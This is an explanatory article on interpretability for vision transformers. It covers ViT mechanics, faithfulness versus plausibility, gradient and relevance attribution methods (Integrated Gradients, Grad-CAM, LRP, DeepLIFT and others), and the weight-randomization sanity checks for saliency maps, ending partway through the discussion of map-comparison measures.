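# Explaining vision transformers: attribution maps, why many fail randomization tests, and concept-based methods

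## How a vision transformer classifies an image, and two ways to explain it

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "school bus". Nearly all modern classifiers are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose constants (the weights) come from training on example images. Because the weights aren't written by hand, nobody can look up why a network called a picture a cat, so researchers have built methods that try to explain such decisions afterward. The best known produce an attribution map, also called a saliency map, which is an array of scores, one per pixel or patch, meant to show how much each part of the image mattered to the output. Other methods are used to search inside the network for concepts, which are properties a person can name or recognize, such as stripes or a wheel.

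Most of these methods were developed when vision networks were convolutional. Vision transformers, a different design, have spread through the field since 2020. They move information around an image in a way that many explanation methods were not designed for, so it helps to go through how they work from start to finish.

### From pixels to tokens

The transformer was originally designed for machine translation. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied it to images with as few changes as possible. The paper's smallest model, ViT-Base, has 12 layers and 86 million weights, and the version with 16×16-pixel patches is called ViT-B/16.

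Suppose a vision transformer receives a color photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. It cuts the photograph into a 14 × 14 grid of 196 square patches. Each patch has 16 × 16 pixels with three color values each, or 768 numbers. The network multiplies these numbers by a learned matrix to get a vector, called the patch's token. In ViT-Base, this vector also happens to have 768 entries.

So far, a token doesn't encode its patch's position in the image, so the network adds a learned position vector to each token. At the start of training, these vectors contain no information about the grid's two-dimensional layout. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that by the end of training, nearby patches have similar position vectors, as do patches in the same row or column.

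The model adds a class token to the 196 patch vectors, making 197 tokens. The class token starts out the same for every image and gathers information from the patches, and the network then makes its prediction from it. Smaller patches give a finer grid but require more computation, since 8-pixel patches turn the same photograph into 785 tokens.

### Attention and the residual stream

Each of the 12 layers first passes information between the tokens through self-attention, then processes each token separately.

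Self-attention runs in several parallel units called heads, 12 per layer in ViT-Base. Within a head, the network computes three short vectors of 64 numbers from every token: a query, a key and a value. To decide how much token i should take from token j, it multiplies the query of i with the key of j entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the square root of 64:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / 8

A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

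aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's output for token i is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. The queries and keys determine how much each token contributes to this output, and the values determine what it contributes. A final learned matrix combines the 12 heads' outputs into one vector of 768 numbers.

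A small feed-forward network then processes each token independently. It expands the token to 3,072 numbers, applies a smooth function called GELU (large positive numbers pass almost unchanged, and large negative ones become nearly zero), and compresses the result back to 768 numbers.

Neither step overwrites anything. The network adds the output of each step to the token that was already there:

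z′ = z + attention(norm(z))

z″ = z′ + feedforward(norm(z′))

Here "norm" rescales each token to a standard size before the step uses it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a study of language models, named this running sum the residual stream. Whatever a layer adds to the stream remains available to every later layer unless some layer cancels it. After 12 layers, the class token is a sum of 25 vectors: its starting value, 12 attention outputs and 12 feed-forward outputs. The network normalizes that sum and multiplies it by a final matrix with one row per class. This produces the logits, or raw class scores, which another softmax converts into probabilities.

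A patch can therefore affect the logits only through attention. Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, measured how much attention improves accuracy by training small vision transformers on 100 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. These models average their patch tokens at the end instead of using a class token, so they can still classify with the attention blocks removed. Accuracy was 78.2% with attention and 69.2% without it. Without attention, each patch in effect votes for a class on its own, and the patches of a single image often spread their top votes over the equivalent of more than 50 classes.

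An attribution map for that restricted network would be easy to make, since it would only need to show how strongly each patch supported the predicted class. The other nine points of accuracy come from mixing patches together, which also makes attribution hard. By the middle layers, the token at the bird's beak may hold information from the wing or the branch. Softmax adds to the difficulty because it makes each head's weights add up to one. A patch can therefore change the output by drawing weight away from other patches, even if it contributes almost nothing itself.

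### What convolutional networks do differently

A convolutional network slides filters, which are small grids of weights, often 3 by 3, across the image. At every position, the network multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath, adds the products, and applies a function called ReLU, which keeps positive results and sets negative ones to zero. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing where in the image the filter's pattern appears. Later layers apply new filters to the feature maps of earlier ones, and the grids get smaller. ResNet-50, a common reference network, ends with 2,048 feature maps of 7 by 7 positions. It averages each map over its 49 positions and computes the logits from the averages.

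A convolutional network assumes that neighboring pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Self-attention makes neither assumption, though it can imitate a convolution, according to *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021). Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image each head attends and found that some heads in the lowest layers already covered most of it, while others attended only to nearby regions. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) found that representations change less from layer to layer in a vision transformer than in a convolutional network, which they traced to this early global mixing and to the residual connections. Without the convolutional assumptions, vision transformers need more training data. When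 trained on ImageNet alone without strong regularization, the first ones scored a few points below ResNets of similar size, and they pulled ahead only with much larger training sets.

The difference matters for attribution because most methods rely on some feature of the convolutional design. Grad-CAM, for instance, builds its map from a network's last feature maps and relies on their nearly linear link to the logit through the averaging step. ViT-B/16 has no such link because it predicts from the class token alone. The final patch tokens have no effect on the logits, so Grad-CAM has to use activations from an earlier point in the network.

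In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested how well an attribution method's performance on one network design predicts its performance on another. They applied 13 methods to eight networks and ranked the methods on each network by how often the highest-scoring pixel fell inside a box around the object. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.35 between pairs of networks, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. At least on this test of location, a method's performance on a ResNet is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on a transformer.

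### Supervised, CLIP, DINO and Swin backbones

Researchers call the trained network underneath a classifier its backbone. The backbones discussed here differ in training or layout, which affects what there is to explain. In the simplest case, a supervised vision transformer learns from images with class labels, and the output to explain is a class logit.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts that they collected from the internet. CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text, trained together on batches of 32,768 pairs to give matching images and texts similar vectors and mismatched ones dissimilar vectors. The image network can be a ResNet or a vision transformer. To classify an image, CLIP compares the image's vector with text vectors for the class names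 or descriptions and uses the scaled similarities as logits. An attribution map for CLIP therefore explains the image's match with a particular piece of text, so rewording the class name changes what the map explains.

DINO learns without labels or captions. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, trained a "student" network to reproduce the output of a "teacher" whose weights are a running average of the student's own. The teacher receives two large crops of an image. The student receives those and several small ones, and must match the teacher's output for a different crop, which pushes it to represent what the crops have in common. According to *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026), DINOv2 also trains the student to match the teacher's vectors at patch positions hidden from the student. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*,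 scaled the approach up to 7 billion weights and distilled the result into smaller models. None of these networks outputs class logits, so someone must train a classifier on top before there is a class decision to explain.

*Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) starts from 4-by-4-pixel patches and restricts attention to windows of 7 by 7 patches. The windows shift from one layer to the next so that information can cross their borders. Between stages, the network merges each group of four neighboring tokens into one. This shrinks a 224-pixel image from a grid of 56 by 56 tokens to one of 7 by 7, through the same resolutions as in a typical convolutional network. Hierarchical designs like this one have no class token, so methods that use the class token's attention can't be applied to them.

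### Where the evidence lies and what the network recognized

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the two kinds of explanation with a photograph of a Northern Flicker, an American woodpecker. A convolutional network classified the bird correctly, and the attribution map put the highest scores on the head, above all on the black eye and a red stripe. The map shows where the evidence lies but not what the network responded to there, which could have been the stripe's color, its shape, or both. The map is also less specific than it looks, because maps for other bird species almost always highlighted the head or upper body too.

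A concept explanation describes what the network recognized. Achtibat and colleagues split the score among the channels of a hidden layer (a channel is one feature map) and looked up the image regions for which each important channel had mattered most. One channel's examples were all red, and another's showed black or brown eyes. Two more responded to dots, which cover the flicker's torso. They added up the contributions and found that the dotted texture mattered most for this prediction, though someone looking at the attribution map would probably have named the head.

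The researchers chose the names "red spot" and "dots" and say that these names rest on a subjective reading of the example images. A concept explanation therefore involves two claims, that the network uses this internal quantity and that the name fits it, and either can be wrong when the other is right. This is also true when the concepts are directions in a network's activations rather than single channels, including directions that a sparse autoencoder (a small network that learns a dictionary of them) finds on its own.

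### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to humans, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. They wrote about language models, but the same distinction applies to image models. The worst case they describe is an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. For example, a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a plausible but false explanation, may be worse off than a judge who sees no explanation at all.

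Looking at a map is not enough to check whether it shows what the network used. In the flicker example, the map highlights the head, and a viewer who knows birds approves because a birdwatcher would look there. But the viewer has compared the map with a birdwatcher's habits, not with the network. A program that highlights whatever stands out from the background would pass the same inspection without any access to the classifier. Viewers can also reject a faithful map. If a network has learned to recognize boats by the water around them, a faithful map will cover the water, and the viewer will conclude that the method is broken.

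Caron and colleagues showed that in a vision transformer trained with DINO, the class token's attention in the last layer closely traces the outlines of objects, so the attention maps look like explanations. *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers* (Brocki, Binda and Chung, 2023) points out that such a map does not depend on the classifier on top. If someone trains one classifier on the frozen network to tell dog breeds apart and another to tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones, the attention map for a given photograph is identical for both, so it cannot faithfully explain both decisions, even if it looks right for the breed.

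Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgment should not be used to test faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also object to using human annotations, which record what a model *should* use, and the same objection applies to boxes drawn around objects. They reject user performance as a test too, and give an invented example in which a system highlights random content words in a text whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights, but the highlights would still be wrong about what the model had used.

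*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that a model's decision process is not directly observable, so researchers rely on proxies that are based on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg add that any explanation simpler than the model loses something, and they prefer measuring degrees of faithfulness to judging an explanation simply faithful or unfaithful. One common proxy is to erase the parts of the image that a map scores highest and see whether the logit falls. Another is to damage the network and see whether the map changes. When researchers tried this in 2018 by replacing the learned weights with random numbers, some popular maps hardly changed.

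## Gradient and relevance maps: how pixel scores are computed

How a method uses the network's weights determines whether its map changes when those weights change, so this section describes each procedure. Every method below starts from a trained network, an image x and the logit S(x) of one class. Most date from 2013 to 2017, and most were meant to fix a defect in an earlier method.

Older attribution methods are still in use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) introduces the field through Integrated Gradients, SHAP, LIME, Grad-CAM, layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT, all of which are at least nine years old. It also cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, so the choice of method has a large effect on the map.

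### The plain gradient

In a linear classifier the logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values, S(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, and the size of wᵢ shows how strongly pixel i affects it. A deep network isn't linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any particular image. The weights of that function are the partial derivatives of the logit:

gᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used these derivatives as an attribution map in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, and they credit Baehrens and colleagues with a similar technique in 2010. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, produces all the derivatives in one backward pass from the logit to the pixels. A color pixel has three values and so three derivatives, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest in absolute value.

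They used the logit rather than the softmax probability. When they generated images to maximize a class's output, they noted that the probability can also rise because the logits of other classes fall.

The gradient measures sensitivity, meaning how much the logit would change if a pixel changed slightly, which is different from how much the pixel contributed. For example, if S = 5x₁ + x₂ with x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 3, the gradient is 5 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, although x₁ contributes only 0.5 to the total and x₂ contributes 3. Gradient maps of real photographs also look noisy, with high scores on scattered pixels that mean nothing to a viewer.

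### Gradient times input, and saturation

Multiplying each derivative by the pixel's value turns sensitivity into something closer to contribution:

aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

In the linear example, this correctly gives 0.5 and 3. For a deep network, *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero.

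The maps look sharper, but some of the sharpness may come from the photograph. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that a black-and-white edge in the image can produce an edge in the product of gradient and input even where the gradient has none. If the network encodes black as 0, black pixels always score 0, so the map for a correctly classified black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball.

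A more basic problem is saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the function is flat, so the gradient is 0, and gradient times input is 2 × 0 = 0. Both methods give x a score of 0, even though x is the only input and moving it from 0 to 2 changed the output from 0 to 1.

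An image classifier's output can saturate when a photograph contains more evidence for a class than the network needs. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a simple example with two inputs, either of which is enough to saturate the output. When both are present, the gradient is zero for each, and removing either one alone does not change the output.

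### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues deal with saturation by looking at more than one point. They choose a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of evidence, such as a black image. They then move in a straight line from the baseline to the real image and average the gradient along the way. The score of pixel i is this average multiplied by the pixel's total change:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

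In the saturation example, the baseline is 0 and the path runs through 2α as α goes from 0 to 1. The slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half, so the average slope is 0.5. Multiplying this by the change in input, 2, gives 1, which is the whole change in output.

In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5% of the exact value. Each point requires its own gradient, so Integrated Gradients takes 20 to 300 times as much computation as a plain gradient.

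### Completeness and the choice of baseline

The result of 1 in the example is no accident. Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline:

Σᵢ IGᵢ = S(x) − S(x′)

Completeness means the scores are in the same units as the logit, so a pixel with a score of 0.3 accounts for a change of 0.3 in the logit. If the scores don't add up to the total change in the logit, the sum needs more points.

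But completeness does little to ensure that the scores are on the right pixels. As Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, there are many unknown scores, and the prediction constrains only their sum. A 224 × 224 color image has 150,528 values to score. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) give two absurd methods that satisfy completeness: one divides the output evenly among all pixels, and the other assigns all of it to the first pixel.

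Sundararajan and colleagues therefore added further requirements, or axioms. One, implementation invariance, requires two networks that compute the same function to receive the same scores. Another, symmetry, requires two inputs with identical roles and values to receive the same score. They argued that the straight path is the only single path that always preserves symmetry. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and prove uniqueness from four different sets of axioms.

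Even when a method is proved to satisfy a set of axioms, someone has to choose those axioms. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of its two inputs, and the inputs are x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Integrated Gradients follows a straight path from a baseline of zero to these values. Because x₁ is the smaller input all along that path, it gets all the credit. A method that raises the inputs one at a time and averages over both orders gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective".

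The choice of baseline also visibly affects the map. Any pixel that equals its baseline value gets a score of exactly zero, because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. With a black baseline, the black ball disappears from the map again. With a white baseline, the ball can receive a score, but the white background can't.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a near-zero output and no visible content. The second condition matters because an attacker can alter a photograph imperceptibly so that the network scores it near zero for a class. If that photograph were the baseline, the map would pick up traces of the alteration. A black image and an image of random noise both meet the two conditions, though black tends to give cleaner edges. Sarpong and Commey list the average input, samples from the training data and a blurred copy of the image as other common choices. In a network that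 subtracts the average color from its inputs, an array of zeros represents that average color rather than black.

None of these baselines is correct in general. An Integrated Gradients map shows how much each pixel contributes to the difference between the image's logit and the baseline's, so the map is incomplete unless the baseline is reported with it.

### SmoothGrad

Integrated Gradients does not remove the speckle from gradient maps. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that the speckle might be faithful, since the network could depend on scattered pixels, but they suspected that the derivatives fluctuate with tiny changes to the image. To check, they gradually changed an image into a copy with random noise too faint for a person to see. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for the pixel they tracked changed sharply.

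SmoothGrad averages the map over many noisy copies of the image:

M̂(x) = (1/n) · Σₖ M(x + εₖ)

Here M is the original map and each εₖ is a fresh sample of Gaussian noise. Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking results when the noise had a standard deviation of 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. The same averaging can be applied to any gradient-based method, including Integrated Gradients.

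Their evidence that SmoothGrad improves the maps is visual. They inspected 200 random images and found its maps more coherent than those of the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients. They describe their explanation of why it works as a conjecture. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the visual evidence supports the maps' plausibility but does not establish their faithfulness. SmoothGrad also does not address saturation. In the example above, moderate noise around x = 2 almost never reaches the part of the function below 1, so the average gradient stays close to 0.

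### DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation

Another way to get cleaner maps is to change the backward pass. The first method to do this was the DeconvNet in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), though its purpose was to show which pattern in an image had activated a particular hidden unit. DeconvNet keeps that unit's activation, sets the others in the layer to zero, and sends the result back toward the pixels. At each layer it reverses the pooling step, applies a ReLU to the signal, and applies the layer's filters in flipped form. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small region, so to reverse it, DeconvNet records where each maximum was and puts the signal back there.

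Simonyan and colleagues showed that this procedure matches ordinary backpropagation except at the ReLUs. Let y be a ReLU's input in the forward pass, and R the signal that reaches it from the layer above in the backward pass. The methods differ in when they let R through:

- The true gradient passes R if y was positive, whatever the sign of R.
- DeconvNet passes R if R is positive, whatever the sign of y.
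- Guided Backpropagation passes R only if both are positive.

In all other cases the signal becomes zero. Four combinations of signs cover every possibility:

| Forward input y | Signal R from above | Gradient | DeconvNet | Guided Backpropagation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guided Backpropagation passes signals only through ReLUs that were active. The original DeconvNet does not have this restriction, although Sundararajan and colleagues say it does.

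*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced Guided Backpropagation to visualize a network without max-pooling. DeconvNet relies on the positions of maxima recorded during max-pooling, and without them it failed to produce recognizable structure for the higher layers. Guided Backpropagation passes a gradient back through a ReLU only where both the ReLU's input and the gradient are positive, which gave sharp images with or without pooling.

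DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation get their sharp maps by deleting negative signals at ReLUs. A negative signal means that raising the unit's activation would lower the output, so both methods also delete evidence against the class. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, compared these methods with the plain gradient on a trained convolutional network and a picture of a tabby cat. When they switched to another class's logit, the gradient map changed greatly, while the DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation maps stayed almost the same. Such maps can't explain why the network chose one class over another. Guided Backpropagation also failed the weight-randomization tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018).

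The ReLU rules don't carry over directly to a standard vision transformer, which uses GELU instead.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, aimed to make maps that depend on the class. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, Guided Backpropagation highlighted almost the same pixels for "tiger cat" as for "boxer". An earlier method, class activation mapping (CAM), distinguished the animals, but it required a network that averages its last feature maps and feeds the averages directly into the final classifier. Other networks needed new final layers and retraining.

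Grad-CAM replaces that restriction with a gradient. It takes the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, written Aᵏ for channel k, and computes the derivative of the class logit with respect to every position in them. Averaging over the Z positions gives each channel one weight:

αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵤᵥ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵤᵥ

The map is the weighted sum of the channels, with negative values set to zero:

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

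For a network that meets CAM's restriction, this gives the CAM map up to a constant factor, apart from the final ReLU. Selvaraju and colleagues added that ReLU to keep only regions that support the class, because without it the maps sometimes covered other objects too. It acts once, on the finished map, whereas Guided Backpropagation discards negative signals at every layer of the backward pass.

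Grad-CAM's maps are coarse. In VGG, a convolutional network popular at the time, the last feature maps have 14 × 14 positions, and Grad-CAM stretches them to the size of the photograph. Selvaraju and colleagues drew boxes around the highlighted regions and compared them with boxes drawn by people on ImageNet. For the top predicted class, Grad-CAM had an error of 56.5%, against 61.1% for plain gradient maps of the same network, which is a modest gain in agreement with human boxes.

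Guided Grad-CAM recovers detail by multiplying the stretched Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map. The result shows the cat's stripes, but the fine detail inside the highlighted region comes from Guided Backpropagation, which barely distinguishes between classes.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides a network's output among the input pixels. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder et al., 2015) defines the output as the "relevance" of the final neuron. Each neuron then distributes its relevance among its inputs, layer by layer, down to the pixels. The total relevance must stay the same at every layer. This property, called conservation, is the counterpart of completeness in Integrated Gradients, except that the total is the output itself rather than the difference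 from the output at a baseline.

The basic rule divides relevance in proportion to what each input contributed in the forward pass. If input i has activation aᵢ and connects to neuron k with weight wᵢₖ, it contributes aᵢwᵢₖ and receives

Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

An input that feeds several neurons adds up the relevance it receives from each. If a neuron has a relevance of 2 and its two inputs contributed 3 and −1, the contributions sum to 2, so dividing the relevance in proportion to them gives the inputs 3 and −1. If the inputs instead contributed 3 and −2.9, the sum is only 0.1, and they receive 60 and −58. Relevance is still conserved, but small differences between large numbers now dominate the map.

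The ε-rule limits this by adding a constant ε to the magnitude of the denominator. With ε = 1, the inputs receive about 5.5 and −5.3. These scores are more stable, but they add up to about 0.2, so relevance is no longer exactly conserved.

The basic LRP rule doesn't explicitly use gradients, but Shrikumar and colleagues proved in 2016 that it is often equivalent to gradient times input. The equivalence is exact when the network's activation functions are piecewise linear, as ReLU is, and each neuron's bias term is included in the denominator, because the activations of the intermediate layers then cancel when the rule is applied repeatedly. Basic LRP therefore has the same saturation problem as gradient times input. In the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), it gives x a score of 0 at x = 2.

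The z⁺ rule departs from the gradient by using only positive contributions. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so these are the contributions with positive weights. Writing w⁺ for a weight with negative values replaced by zero, the rule is

Rᵢ = Σₖ Rₖ · aᵢw⁺ᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕw⁺ₕₖ

For the neuron with contributions of 3 and −1, the first input now receives the full relevance of 2. Scores don't become extremely large when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, and if the output is positive, every pixel score is zero or higher.

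The z⁺ rule comes from the deep Taylor decomposition of Montavon and colleagues, who wanted maps that are both conservative and non-negative. They start from a "root" of the function, an input similar to the image for which the output is zero, such as the same photograph with the object blurred out. They then multiply the gradient at the root by the difference between the image and the root. Finding such a root for a whole network takes a lot of computation, so they apply the idea to one neuron at a time, which leads to simple propagation rules. They state that non-negative maps assume the image contains no evidence against the class. The z⁺ rule can't show such evidence when it exists, and it doesn't use the sizes of the negative weights in the layers it passes through.

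Users often mix LRP rules within a network. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applied the ε-rule with ε = 1 to the final classification layer and the αβ-rule to the convolutional layers. The αβ-rule weights positive and negative contributions separately and becomes the z⁺ rule when all the weight is on the positive ones. LRP is thus a family of methods, and a result for one set of rules may not hold for another. The rules above also assume neurons that sum weighted inputs, so attention needs its own rules, which AttnLRP later provided.

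### DeepLIFT

Like Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT compares the image with a chosen baseline, which Shrikumar and colleagues call a reference, but it needs only one backward pass. It first runs both inputs through the network and records how much every neuron's activation differs between them. For a neuron with input x and output y, call these differences Δx and Δy. In place of a derivative, DeepLIFT uses a multiplier:

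m = Δy/Δx

This is the Rescale rule, which applies to functions with one input, such as ReLU. For a weighted sum, the multipliers are the weights. DeepLIFT multiplies together the multipliers along each path from the output to a pixel, adds up the results for all paths, and multiplies the total by the pixel's difference from the reference. The scores sum to the difference in output, so DeepLIFT satisfies completeness.

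In the saturation example, 1 − x falls from 1 at the reference to −1 at x = 2, a change of −2. The ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0, a change of −1, so its multiplier is 0.5. The two subtractions have multipliers of −1 each. The product of the three multipliers is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change of 2 in x gives a score of 1, the same as Integrated Gradients.

DeepLIFT also avoids sudden jumps in its scores. A ReLU that subtracts 10 from its input x outputs 0 until x exceeds 10. As x crosses that threshold, gradient times input jumps from 0 to just over 10, though the output barely changes. DeepLIFT's score, with a reference input of 0, rises gradually from 0 along with the output.

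The shortcut costs it implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues give two small networks that produce the same output for every input:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, f and g both output 1. With a reference of zero, the Rescale rule gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in f, but 2 and −1 in g. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 in both. If an explanation should describe how the output depends on the pixels, the Rescale rule's two sets of scores can't both be right. If it should describe the process inside the network, which is how Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness, then different scores for different processes are at least defensible.

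The Rescale rule also has trouble with inputs that matter jointly. When the output is the minimum of two inputs, the rule gives all the credit to the smaller one, as Integrated Gradients does. Shrikumar and colleagues considered this misleading and added the RevealCancel rule, which treats positive and negative contributions separately so that both inputs can receive credit.

### Methods that only query the model

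Some methods only observe how the network's output changes when the image is altered, so they work on a vision transformer without modification. The simplest is occlusion. Zeiler and Fergus slid a gray square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face changed the top prediction to "tennis ball". RISE applies many random masks, each hiding many parts of the image, and averages them, giving more weight to masks that left the class score high. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, switches regions of the image on and off and fits a simple model, typically a linear one, to the network's responses. SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, estimates Shapley values, a concept from game theory. A region's Shapley value is the average change in output when it is added to the regions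 already present, taken over every possible order of adding them. There are too many orders to calculate this exactly for pixels, so programs sample orders or group pixels into larger regions. All four methods need many runs of the network and a choice of what to put in place of a hidden region. A gray square or a black patch may be unlike anything in the training images, and the output can then drop because the picture looks unusual, even if the hidden region didn't matter.

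## The randomization tests and which methods failed them

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues deliberately damaged classifiers and checked whether the attribution maps changed. They tested eight methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients with and without SmoothGrad's averaging, Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM. An explanation of a trained network should depend on what the network learned, so if the map stays the same after that learning is destroyed, it can't have been showing what the network learned.

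They put this more generally in terms of invariances, which are changes to the model or the data that leave a method's output unchanged. Every method has some, and whether one matters depends on what the map is for. Someone debugging a network wants to learn about its weights, so a map that is the same for any weights is useless to them. The plain gradient of a linear model avoids this problem entirely, because the map is the weights themselves. An edge detector is at the other extreme, since it traces the same outlines in a photograph whatever classifier someone wants to explain.

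The tests can rule a method out, but passing them is little evidence that the scores are on the right pixels. A program that used the network's weights to seed a random number generator, and output the resulting noise as its map, would react to any change in the weights and explain nothing. Sarpong and Commey therefore call the tests necessary but not sufficient.

### Randomizing the weights

The largest experiment used Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Its five highest-scoring classes include the correct one for 93.9% of test images. The main version of the weight randomization test is a cascade:

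1. Compute the map for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, which produces the logits, with random numbers.
3. Compute the map for the same image again and compare it with the original.
4. Randomize the next layer down as well, compare again, and continue until no trained weights are left.

Randomizing Inception v3 took 17 stages: the logit layer, 11 blocks of filters of mixed sizes, and five early convolutional layers. At each stage, Adebayo and colleagues also randomized the biases and the constants the network uses to normalize its activations. They drew the new values from a bell curve with the extremes cut off, and got the same results with a uniform distribution.

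Randomizing the top layer, the first stage of the test, already makes the network's predictions worthless. The network still computes all its trained features, but it combines them into class scores at random. If a method explains the prediction, its output should therefore change at this stage, well before the randomization reaches the layers that process edges and colors.

The second version of the test randomizes one layer at a time and leaves the others trained, which isolates each layer's effect on the map. In the cascade, all the layers above an early layer are already random when that layer is randomized.

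They also ran both versions on two small networks, one with two convolutional layers and the other fully connected with three hidden layers. They trained these on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing in the same format. On MNIST, the two networks reached 99.2% and 98.7% accuracy before the randomization.

### Measuring whether a map has changed

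Two maps can look alike and still rank the pixels differently, so the result depends on the measure used to compare them. Adebayo and colleagues used four measures. They first scaled every map to the range from −1 to 1, so none of the measures can detect a change in the overall size of the scores.

Two of the measures are versions of Spearman's rank correlation. It ranks the pixels by score in each map and compares the ranks. If dᵢ is the difference between pixel i's two ranks, n is the number of pixels and no scores tie, the correlation is

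ρ = 1 − 6 Σᵢ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

The rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The signed version ranks the scores as they are, so strongly negative pixels come last. The absolute version ranks their absolute values, so strongly negative pixels rank as high as strongly positive ones.

The results depend heavily on whether the rank correlation uses absolute or signed scores. Suppose three pixels score 3, −2 and 1 with the trained network, and −3, 2 and 1 with the randomized one. The absolute correlation is 1, because the sizes haven't changed. The signed correlation is −1, because the pixels that counted most for and against the class have swapped places. If a random half of the scores in a large map changed sign, the signed correlation would fall to about 0 and the absolute one would stay at 1.

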